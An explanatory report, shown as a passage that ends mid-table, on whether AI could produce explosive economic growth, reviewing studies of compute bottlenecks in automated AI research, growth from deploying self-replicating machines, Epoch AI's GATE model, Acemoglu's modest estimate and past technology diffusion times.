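| Computing power's share of research costs | Limit if elasticity is 0.5 | Limit if elasticity is 0.7 | Limit if elasticity is 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 3 times | 13 times | about 20,000 times |
| One half | 2 times | 5 times | about 500 times |
| Two thirds | 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 38 times |
| Three quarters | 1.3 times | 2 times | 13 times |

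These limits are lower than those in Benjamin Jones's model of research at the same elasticity. The laboratory in his model can use the money it saves on researchers to buy more of whatever is still scarce, but the company here can't buy more chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of developing leading models. If computing power accounts for the rest, the limit on the speedup at an elasticity of 0.7 is 2.6 times, not 5. A company that made AI research 2.6 times as fast would gain a large lead over its rivals, but the loop would soon stop adding speed, because further copies of the AI would add almost nothing and ideas would keep getting harder to find.

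The elasticity of 0.7 comes from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing, which is a poor guide to AI research. Epoch AI says that at this value any runaway loop would end before software efficiency had improved tenfold, but that it knows of no good estimate for AI research. As the last column shows, an elasticity of 0.9 would put the limit so high that other obstacles would probably stop the loop first.

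### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company can easily substitute computing power for researchers, it should respond by buying far more computing power per employee. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the change in price should make little difference. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared each company's computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing power, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year.

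Whitfill and Wu first got an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power. But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best current ones, and these models have grown so much that a company could have far more chips than before without being able to run more of these experiments. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured computing power by the number of such experiments it could support, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

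The two results have opposite implications for the loop. If the elasticity is above one, software progress accelerates when r is greater than one. If the elasticity is exactly one, progress accelerates when r times labour's share of research costs is greater than one, so r must exceed 2 if labour's share is half. If the elasticity is below one, progress keeps accelerating only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that even a fixed team of people would keep speeding up, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

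Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used to train its models, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 percent of research computing power went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if it never changed, but Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio could make the second estimate badly wrong, because they in effect assumed that the number of large experiments had stayed constant.

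The first result is also fragile. Calculating the price of computing power in a different way lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes the two results as qualitatively similar, but they fall on opposite sides of one, the value that matters most. Wages, chip prices and model sizes also followed fairly steady trends over the decade, so the 27 observations contain much less information than 27 independent ones would.

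A common reply to the bottleneck argument is that smarter researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose better ideas, design experiments that answer several questions at once, and use small models to predict what would happen in large ones. Whitfill and Wu's formula allows for this. If researchers can draw accurate conclusions from experiments a thousandth of the full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many.

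Getting better at using small experiments could raise AI researchers' output a great deal, but a one-time improvement wouldn't remove the bottleneck. Once they had become a thousand times better, the number of chips would limit them again, so they would have to keep improving to keep the loop going. Small experiments may also miss some of the most valuable ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that better algorithms for the main stage of training had cut costs by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. A researcher who tested everything on small models would have underestimated many of those improvements.

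Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. This is true if the models being tested stay equally advanced. But if the company also uses the better algorithms to build more advanced models, and must test new ideas on models that advanced, the number of useful experiments may not rise.

A direct test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests this but notes that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still for companies to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

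### How strong is the loop now?

The argument so far has mostly assumed that AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight coauthors look for a condition that applies while people still do much of the work. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in chips, human researchers or other outside inputs.

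In their core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI raises the productivity of research, and more productive research finds better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

- the returns to research (r)
- the gain in AI capability from more efficient algorithms
- the gain in research productivity from more capable AI

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than one.

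Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while the numbers of researchers and chips have also roughly tripled. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Judging by how scores rise with the computing power used in training, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points, which is equivalent to 6.5 points for each increase by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms). The last number must therefore be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

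Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, which adds about 7 points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 15 percent, productivity nearly triples. That is roughly the increase needed to triple efficiency again the following year.

As a rough check, they compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the company's first coding agent. There was no good evidence then that AI made software engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, compounded, well short of the 15 percent threshold. Reaching that threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

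The true figure is probably lower than 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to people's share of the work. The staff were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If the real gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, as the median answers about value in METR's survey of technical workers suggest, the result is 2 to 4 percent per point.

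The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering every stage of development, that algorithms have been improving tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, below their rough estimate of 9 percent. If algorithms have improved only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold is 18 percent. The calculation makes it unlikely that the loop was already self-sustaining, but we can't use it to tell how close the loop was.

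Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to bring a larger gain than the last. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models were almost useless for research. Cunningham and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, a sign that the agents had become much more valuable to its researchers.

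The theory gives another reason to expect an increase. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the gain from each point depends on how much of the budget goes on running AI:

gain in research productivity per point = share of research spending that goes on running AI × value of one point

Cunningham and colleagues infer from older studies that one point is worth about 15 to 30 percent more copies of the AI. If running AI takes up a tenth of the budget, each point raises research productivity by only 1.5 to 3 percent. For a gain of 15 percent per point, running AI would have to take up between half and all of the budget. No company publishes this share, although it would help outsiders judge how strong the loop is.

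Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. AI will probably improve some parts of AI development much faster than others, especially those where a computer can check the result quickly. Some of these gains are limited. If software already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can at most double its speed. Progress could accelerate while AI finds these gains, then slow down when the remaining improvements depend on work AI can't yet do. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt".

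### Efficiency and capability

Jones's equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough mediocre researchers can always replace an excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible in AI research. No number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same may be true of copies of an AI system that can't do some essential part of the work.

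Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of that work a chip can support. If only efficiency improves, the company has an enormous amount of AI labour for the tasks AI can do but must wait for people to finish the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of them. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

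The condition for efficiency is much like the earlier one. Tadepalli estimates that each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient at tasks it could already do, while the number of researchers has grown about 2.4 times. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates is 1.07, just above the required value of one, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete record of when AI became able to do each research task. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of their growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Judging by the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work it previously couldn't. This gives an estimate of 3.45, far above the required value, but with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

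In a simulation that drew each input at random from its plausible range, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't the probability of an acceleration, since the figure depends on how wide the ranges are. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of cases is more robust. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving, and knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

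The capability estimate is less secure than it appears from these numbers, because it assumes that AI learns short tasks before long ones. A senior researcher might take ten minutes to decide which of three ideas to test on a thousand chips, but AI may learn to make that decision well only after it learns to write software that takes a person a week, and people at OpenAI still make such decisions.

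Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so a favourable result in the model means only that a shortage of researchers wouldn't stop the loop. Like Cunningham and colleagues, Tadepalli estimates the returns to research by dividing one growth rate by another. Erdil and colleagues found that this method gave a value nearly three times too high for Stockfish. The two studies also use much the same data, so the fact that both find an r close to one shouldn't greatly increase our confidence that the true value is near one.

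### From better AI to higher output

The condition for the software loop doesn't include economic output. AI only has to get better at improving AI, which may take a much narrower set of skills than being useful to a hospital or a building firm.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Companies can train AI to write faster code because a computer can run the code and measure the result within seconds, millions of times a day. It is much harder to check whether AI has handled a difficult customer well or given a business good advice, and the results may take months to appear. Companies also have far less data on such work. As algorithms improve, AI might therefore soon become better than any person at improving them, but improve only slightly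 at most other jobs.

Suppose that software efficiency doubles in 12 months, then again in 11 months and again in 10. The first doubling makes AI 8 percent more useful in the rest of the economy, the second 4 percent and the third 2 percent. AI research is accelerating, but AI's usefulness to everyone else is growing more slowly, at 8 percent a year, then about 4 and then less than 3. Broad capabilities accelerate too only if the doublings speed up enough to outweigh any fall in what each one adds.

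Narrow and broad progress overlap. AI that is good at improving algorithms would probably also be good at mathematics and most programming, and programming is a large industry. Cunningham and colleagues can imagine AI solving long-standing mathematical problems and finding new materials by computer simulation while making slow progress in less orderly work. Narrow progress could also become broad suddenly. If AI researchers found an algorithm that let AI learn a new job from a few examples, as people do, the shortage of data on ordinary jobs would matter much less.

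Epoch AI expects most progress in AI to come from more computing power rather than better ideas, and considers a runaway software loop unlikely. The evidence on returns to research and on the bottleneck is too weak to support much confidence either way. But even if Erdil and Barnett are wrong about the loop, they could still be right that widespread automation will produce most of the economic growth.

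Software progress can add to output even if AI learns no new skills, because it makes existing AI cheaper to run. Suppose AI does as much work outside AI research as 1 percent of the human workforce, and a software loop makes it ten times as efficient. The same chips could then do as much work as 10 percent of the workforce. With an elasticity of output to labour of 0.6, this would raise output by about 5 percent, a large one-time gain that would not permanently raise the growth rate.

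The economic gain would also be smaller if AI could do only some kinds of work, since customers might not need ten times as much text or code. A company might prefer to keep the freed chips for its own research, especially if it believed a rival was close behind. In that case, faster AI research would at first leave a smaller share of the available AI for the rest of the economy.

Employers would then have to start using the new systems. A model that improves every month doesn't shorten the time a hospital needs to test a new system, train its staff and satisfy its regulator. Rapid improvement might even lengthen that time, if managers expect a much better system to arrive before they have finished installing the current one. Cunningham and colleagues also think political opposition could stop a technically possible acceleration. They cite a report that local resistance led to the cancellation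 of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Without new data centres, both the software loop and the wider economy would have fewer chips, and a company would have to choose between running experiments and serving customers.

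## How fast could growth become through deployment without faster research?

AI could make the economy grow much faster without making research any faster. If machines could do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, growth would depend mainly on how quickly each machine paid for itself and how much of the proceeds people reinvested, rather than on the number of workers.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares automating production with automating research across many growth models. The September 2025 revision concludes that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not.

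### Machines that make machines

In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, machines can replace workers completely. Output is then the sum of what machines and workers produce, and each new machine adds as much as the last because a shortage of people no longer limits its usefulness.

Suppose each machine costs c and produces output worth v a year. People reinvest a share s of output in new machines, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year. Once there are so many machines that workers produce only a tiny part of the total, N machines produce v × N, which pays for s × v × N ÷ c new ones. Subtracting the d × N that wear out and dividing by N gives:

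growth rate = s × v/c − d

For example, if 100 machines each produce goods worth twice their own cost in a year, their output is enough to buy 200 more machines. If people reinvest 30 percent of it, they buy 60, and if 20 of the old machines wear out, they end the year with 140. At these rates, output grows by 40 percent each year.

| Yearly output ÷ cost (v/c) | Time a machine takes to produce its own cost | Growth, with s = 0.3 and d = 0.2 |
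| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.67 | 18 months | 0% a year |
| 1 | 12 months | 10% a year |
| 2 | 6 months | 40% a year |
| 3 | 4 months | 70% a year |

Explosive growth of 30 percent a year requires a v/c of about 1.7, so each machine has to produce output worth its own cost in about seven months. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts US output in 2019 at about $20 trillion and the capital stock at about $70 trillion, a ratio of about 0.3. Much of that capital is buildings that last for decades, so it can pay for itself slowly and still be worth having. But at a ratio of 0.3, machines that merely replaced workers wouldn't produce explosive growth.

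The cost c has to include everything a machine needs to do its work. Counting only the robot's price, a robot that costs $50,000 and produces $100,000 a year has a v/c of 2. If it also needs $50,000 worth of chips, power supply and factory space, v/c is 1, and growth falls from 40 percent to 10 percent.

None of this growth requires a new idea, since v and c never change. If machines keep getting better or cheaper, v/c rises and growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek show that in standard models, any fall in saving in response to rapid growth would be too slow to stop the acceleration.

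The result also holds if AI is expensive at first. Suppose a machine can do everything a worker does but costs ten times as much. If wages rise by 2 percent a year and the machine's cost stays the same, the machine becomes competitive after about 116 years. Cheaper AI would shorten the wait, but rising wages alone would eventually make the machine competitive.

In a milder case, machines can make machines, but people still have to provide much of what consumers buy, such as childcare. If capital has a weight of 0.4 in producing consumer goods and services, and the number of machines grows by 40 percent a year, consumption grows by 16 percent a year. This assumes a production function in which extra machines always add some output. If human work limits output more strictly, consumption can't grow much faster than human productivity, however many machines there are.

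### Why automating research alone is less certain

Twice as many machines, doing every job, make twice as many goods. Research has no such guarantee, because ideas can get harder to find.

Suppose capital can replace researchers but not other workers. With a constant workforce, output then grows roughly in proportion to technology. Firms invest a steady share of output, so research capital grows at the same pace. As in the software feedback loop, progress accelerates only if r exceeds one. At the economy-wide estimate of about a third, the loop fades. Doubling technology also doubles research capital, but that raises technology by only another quarter. If the workforce is growing, automating research still raises technology's long-run growth rate from a third of the workforce's growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year when the workforce grows by 1 percent a year.

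Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why r could be higher once AI does the research. A company could build one larger AI system instead of adding separate researchers who have to talk to each other. It could also run many copies of its best system, whereas human research has had to recruit less able people as it expanded. Correcting for that decline in ability raises the estimate of r to about 0.6, still below one. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves it, so r could be around 5 for chips if chip research hasn't benefited much from discoveries elsewhere.

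Other factors could limit how much AI speeds up research. Some experiments can't start until earlier ones finish, and past some point more researchers wouldn't help. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Trammell argues that progress may be capped even with millions of AI researchers, because it is difficult to divide up research and recombine the results. Firms may also lose interest in research if rivals overtake each invention before it has earned back its cost.

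Even without a lasting acceleration, automated research could produce a burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The burst could also bring machines that can do all other work sooner, so automating research might lead to rapid growth mainly by making automated production possible.

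### Land and other fixed resources

If output depends on both machines and something in fixed supply, such as land, each new machine has less of the fixed resource to work with, and growth eventually slows. How much it slows depends on the fixed resource's share of output.

Suppose land earns 5 percent of output and machines earn the other 95 percent. TFP grows by 0.8 percent a year, as it has recently, so research is no faster than before. In the long run, the number of machines grows at the same rate as output, g:

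g = 0.8 + 0.95 × g, so g = 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16 percent a year

With today's weight of about 0.4 on capital, the same TFP growth would raise output per hour by only 1.3 percent a year in the long run. Full automation of production therefore multiplies the long-run growth that results from ordinary technical progress by about twelve. Growth under full automation depends heavily on land's share, since a share of 10 percent gives 8 percent growth and a share of 2 percent gives 40 percent. If TFP stopped growing, long-run growth would fall to zero.

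The economy could grow faster than 16 percent a year for a long time before slowing to that rate. If the machines in the earlier example started at 40 percent growth and land had a 5 percent share, growth would take about 20 years to fall to 30 percent. By then, output would be more than 700 times as large, and nobody can know whether land would still matter as little as the formula assumes. If nothing could substitute for land, its share would rise and growth would slow much sooner.

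Trammell and Korinek think natural resources are unlikely to be a hard limit any time soon, because income from them is less than 5 percent of output and that share isn't noticeably rising. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar view by looking at physical quantities. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching Earth would allow energy use to grow about a thousandfold. Even if output could only grow a hundredfold, it could grow by 30 percent a year for about 17 years before reaching that limit. In practice, a tighter limit could be how quickly anyone can get permission to build on the land or connect a new power plant, which these totals don't measure.

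### What an AI worker would cost

Whether v/c could be high enough depends on the price of AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap it would have to be, using a model in which AI workers need ordinary capital as well as chips, and technology stays constant. Ignoring wear, output grows by at least 30 percent a year if:

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The cost here is the investment needed to get as much work as one person does. The limit is about $15,000 if the economy reinvests 20 percent of its output and about $27,000 if it reinvests 30 percent.

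To estimate the actual cost, they combined the 2023 price of AI chips with an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. This also came to about $15,000, the limit for a 20 percent saving rate. If the brain does ten times as much computation, near the top of the range they consider, the cost rises to $150,000 and their formula gives growth of only about 6 percent.

The estimate assumes that AI software can match the brain's efficiency in every job, which nobody has shown. It also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost around $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, the same formula would give growth of about 7 percent rather than 30. But many AI workers wouldn't need a body, and a robot can work more shifts than a person. Chip prices have been halving about every two and a half years, so computing costs could fall to a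 sixteenth of their current level in a decade. Robot prices may therefore affect how fast an automated economy could grow more than chip prices do.

AI labour would also start from a small base. The chips that could run 10 million virtual researchers would add only about 6 percent to the US workforce of roughly 165 million. If the number of AI workers kept doubling every ten months, it would match that workforce after a little over three years. This growth would be very fast, but its effect on output would be modest for the first year or two.

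### Slow investment and adjustment costs

In the machine example, people turn savings into working machines immediately, but real factories take years to plan and build. Erdil and Besiroglu model this delay by letting investment adjust gradually towards the amount people want to invest. They report that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly.

Their equations don't fully support this. If turning savings into working machines takes an average of one year in the 40 percent example, growth falls to about 27 percent. With an average delay of three years, it falls to about 19 percent. Both rates are still far above today's, but either delay alone would keep the example below the threshold for explosive growth.

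Building quickly also costs more, because firms compete for the same electricians, construction sites and specialised equipment. Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost. A common assumption is that it rises with the square of investment:

total cost = I + a × I² ÷ (2 × K)

Here I is the value of the new machines, K is the value of the existing stock, and a measures how hard it is to expand quickly. If a is 2, adding machines worth 10 percent of the stock costs 10 percent more than their normal price, and adding machines worth 40 percent of the stock costs 40 percent more. At this value, growth in the example falls from 40 percent to about 22 percent. (The 2 is only for illustration. If machines could also do the electricians' work, the true value might be lower than in any past investment boom.)

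The best historical comparison is probably China, which grew about 10 percent a year while it caught up with richer countries, and about 15 percent in some years. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that 30 percent is only twice this peak and that AI would help with the building. But China could copy factories and techniques from other countries and draw on a large supply of imported equipment, while a world economy trying to grow at 30 percent would have to produce all of its own. China's record makes 10 to 15 percent growth look achievable, but it is much weaker evidence for 30 percent.

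### Physical tasks and regulation

Trammell and Korinek's result requires machines to do physical work as well as office work. Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow progress in robotics one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth. Even an enormous increase in output does not require explosive growth if it happens slowly. In their example, world output rises ten-thousandfold over 80 years with growth of only 12 percent a year.

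They reply, first, that AI that can do everything would plausibly need at most about 10 billion times as much computing power as AI that noticeably affects the economy. They expect better chips, better software and more spending to close even that gap within 30 to 40 years at most. Second, the last tasks to be automated would bring the largest gains, because they would be holding back everything else. A steady rate of automation could therefore produce slow growth at first and extremely fast growth at the end.

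The second reply fails if machines remain too expensive for some important physical tasks, because the final surge comes only once automation is complete. The first reply also assumes that computing power is the main obstacle to better robots, but developers may also need large amounts of data from robots working in real homes and factories, which they can't collect as fast as they can buy chips.

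Governments could slow deployment by restricting the largest training runs, requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals, or interpreting copyright law so that AI companies can't use much of their training data. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the huge data centres behind modern AI make it easier to regulate than most software. But they doubt such limits would last for decades, because any country that relaxed them could gain enormous wealth and military power, and falling costs would make the rules harder to enforce.

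Their main historical example is Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and Britain repealed the rules in the 1840s. This is good evidence that governments struggle to keep a valuable technology from spreading abroad. It is less relevant to a rule that a doctor must approve each treatment, since a hospital can't easily hide how it treats patients. Such rules could leave most industries free to automate while keeping people at work in some of the largest ones.

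Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, by which they mean a chance of 10 to 33 percent. They give the same rating to slow automation, and to fixed resources and slow investment taken together. If these three obstacles were independent, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be between 30 and 73 percent. But Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the obstacles are related, so an economy that could overcome one would probably find the others easier too. Overall, they judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all economic tasks. That estimate includes growth from automated research, so the chance through deployment alone should be somewhat lower.

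### GATE

Epoch AI has built a computer model called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) that combines many of these forces. The accompanying paper, *GATE* (2025), describes the model's three connected parts.

The first part turns spending on chips, chip research and better algorithms into computing power. The second turns computing power into automation. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adds the same share of all tasks to what AI can do, until it can do them all. The remaining computing power runs "digital workers" that do the automated tasks. In the third part, people, digital workers, capital and land produce output, and some of that output pays for more chips and research. An imaginary planner chooses every investment to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time.

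GATE is closer to a model of deployment than of automated research, because most of its growth comes from adding digital workers and capital. The planner also pays for research on chips and algorithms, but AI does none of that research, and TFP in the rest of the economy never changes.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, predicted growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. It exceeds 30 percent once AI can do about 50 to 70 percent. Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how early this happened, because the default elasticity of substitution between tasks is only about 0.6, so the tasks people still do limit the gains from automating the others.

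A rough calculation shows how growth can be so high. Suppose AI does 30 percent of tasks in unlimited quantities, and the people who used to do them move to the other 70 percent. At an elasticity of 0.6, the economy's effective labour rises to about 2.5 times its original level. With a weight of 0.6 on labour, output rises by about 70 percent even if nobody invests in more ordinary capital. That is growth of about 20 percent a year if it happens over three years, but less than 3 percent a year if it takes 20. So the prediction depends as much on how fast the economy puts digital workers to use as on how many tasks AI can do.

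Potlogea and Ho also ran a more cautious version in which workers displaced by AI can't move to other tasks, investors are unsure whether AI will ever do more than 30 percent of tasks, and the planner undervalues research. Growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and becomes explosive around full automation.

They themselves don't believe the default predictions. The defaults imply growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. The defaults also imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output, when the largest announced project was worth $500 billion. Adding investor uncertainty and undervalued research lowers the implied investment to about 15 percent of output, still far more than actual spending.

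Potlogea and Ho take this gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It probably does underinvest somewhat, because companies can't capture all the benefits of their research. But investors would have strong reasons to invest far more if they expected anything like the profits GATE implies. Potlogea and Ho admit that they can't identify the main cause of the gap, and it is at least as likely that GATE makes automation too fast or too easy.

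Several omissions make GATE's predictions too high. The model includes adjustment costs for chips and other capital, but no delay while employers learn to use a new system. Epoch AI acknowledges in its announcement, *GATE* (2025), that the model lets AI replace people in every task without needing robots or other extra equipment. The model also leaves out shortages of training data and the possibility that a few AI companies could keep prices high. But it also omits all technological progress outside AI and any AI contribution to research, which lowers its predictions.

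Epoch AI's announcement of its GATE model puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI says that such results depend on the chosen assumptions and aren't its own forecasts. GATE shows that ordinary economic bottlenecks don't rule out very fast growth from deployment, but it doesn't give good reason to expect any particular rate.

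### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise US productivity by only 0.71 percent over ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). His method multiplies two numbers:

productivity gain = share of output that AI affects × average cost saving

Acemoglu estimates that AI will lower the cost of tasks that account for about 5 percent of output. His result implies an average saving of roughly 14 percent on those tasks, so the economy could produce the same amount with 0.7 percent fewer resources (14 percent of 5 percent). Over a decade, that is a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year. Extra investment can add to this, and Potlogea and Ho give his estimate of the total gain in GDP as less than 2 percent over the decade.

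AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold gap between Acemoglu's 0.71 percent and a scenario from Korinek in which growth reaches 18 percent a year. But the 0.71 percent is a ten-year total, so the gap between the annual rates is about 250-fold.

Most of the difference comes from the share of work that AI affects. Acemoglu distinguishes easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple connection between action and result, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class. He expects AI to contribute little to the hard tasks within ten years. AI's strength in programming partly fits this distinction, because a computer can check whether code works. But a program that takes a skilled person several hours to write lacks a simple connection between action and result, and AI systems now complete many tasks of that kind. His 5 percent share therefore looks too low for a ten-year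 forecast, though it could fairly describe how much work employers change in the first few years.

The same formula gives a much larger gain if AI affects more of the economy and saves more. If AI affected 30 percent of output and saved half the cost, productivity would rise by 15 percent over ten years, or about 1.4 percent a year. That would be faster than recent TFP growth, but nowhere near explosive. The formula can't produce explosive growth because it counts each saving as a one-time gain and leaves out reinvestment, where the income from machines is used to build more machines. It is therefore suitable for limited automation but not for full automation.

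The estimate also leaves out new science. Trammell and Korinek cite it as an example of work on AI's effect on production rather than on research. A drug that AI helps to discover, or a new industry, wouldn't count as a cheaper way to do an existing task. Over ten years, this omission probably matters less than the 5 percent assumption, because research usually takes many years to raise productivity. It would matter more over several decades.

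### How long earlier technologies took to spread

Both GATE and Acemoglu's formula depend on how quickly employers adopt AI. AI Frontiers estimates that electricity took roughly 40 years to spread through the economy and computers roughly 20. The effect of such delays on growth is easy to calculate if automation eventually raises output by a fixed amount.

| Eventual increase in output | Extra growth if it takes 40 years | 20 years | 10 years |
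| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.7% a year | 3.5% a year | 7% a year |
| 10 times | 6% a year | 12% a year | 26% a year |
| 100 times | 12% a year | 26% a year | 58% a year |

A technology that doubled output would be one of the most important ever invented, but if it spread at the speed of electrification, it would add less than 2 percentage points to annual growth. Explosive growth through deployment alone requires both a very large gain in output and much faster adoption than in the past.

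Part of the delay comes from having to reorganise work. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast the light bulb with the electric dynamo. Light bulbs made work safer and easier to see, but once every workplace had them, the extra growth ended. Dynamos and motors first replaced the belts that carried power to a factory's machines. Factory owners could then place machines where the work required them instead of where the belts could reach, which brought further gains. Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to prompt similar changes, but warn that revolutionary technologies have historically taken a long time to spread through the economy.

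AI could spread faster than electricity did because much of it runs on computers and networks that employers already have. It could also help with its own adoption, for instance by preparing the documents a regulator requires. These advantages are greatest for office work. A warehouse or building firm may still have to buy robots, train staff to work alongside them and change its premises.

Past adoption times are also a better guide to partial automation than to machines that can make machines. A hospital or an old factory has to change how its staff work, but a new factory can be designed for machines from the start. If such factories could supply and build each other, they could expand without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Their growth would then depend more on construction times, permits and electricity supply than on adoption times like the 40 years that electrification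 took.

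## What do models that include both channels predict?

Most of the models so far automate either production or research and leave people to do the other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model the automation of both. Producing goods and ideas requires many tasks, which machines gradually take over from people. Growth can stay steady for a long time while machines do a growing share of the work, because the tasks that people still do limit total output. But growth can also explode if machines do everything in both production and research, and in one of their examples it explodes even though machines do only part of the work in each.

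Two papers from 2026 build on this framework and reach very different results. In one, output becomes infinite within six years of AI taking over software research. In the other, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above their old trend.

### The condition for hyperbolic growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out how much AI has to do in each part of the economy before growth keeps speeding up by itself. They separate software research and chip research from general research, which covers everything else. Growth is hyperbolic if this sum is greater than one:

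automated share of production + 1 × automated share of software research + 5 × automated share of chip research + 0.53 × automated share of general research

In these models, growth is "explosive" if its rate keeps rising, even if that rate is still far below 30 percent a year.

The easiest way to understand the weights is to trace a 1 percent increase in AI labour through the economy. AI labour depends on the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the software they run. Suppose AI does 10 percent of the work everywhere.

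| Part of the economy | Effect of 1 percent more AI labour | Further increase in AI labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production | Output rises by 0.1%, which pays for 0.1% more chips | 0.1% |
| Software research | Research effort rises by 0.1%, and r is 1 | 0.1% |
| Chip research | Research effort rises by 0.1%, and r is 5 | 0.5% |
| General research | Research effort rises by 0.1%, which raises output by 0.053% and pays for more chips | 0.053% |
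| Total | | 0.75% |

Each 1 percent increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of 0.75 percent, so the effect fades with each round. If the further increase were above 1 percent, each round would be larger than the last.

The weight on general research is consistent with the economy-wide r of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues. Multiplying 0.32 by about 1.7, to include the ordinary capital that accumulates when TFP rises, gives about 0.53.

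The four weights add up to 7.53, so AI needs to do a little over 13 percent of the work everywhere (1 ÷ 7.53) to reach the threshold. Chip research then supplies about two-thirds of the total (5 ÷ 7.53).

| What AI does | Sum | Long-run result |
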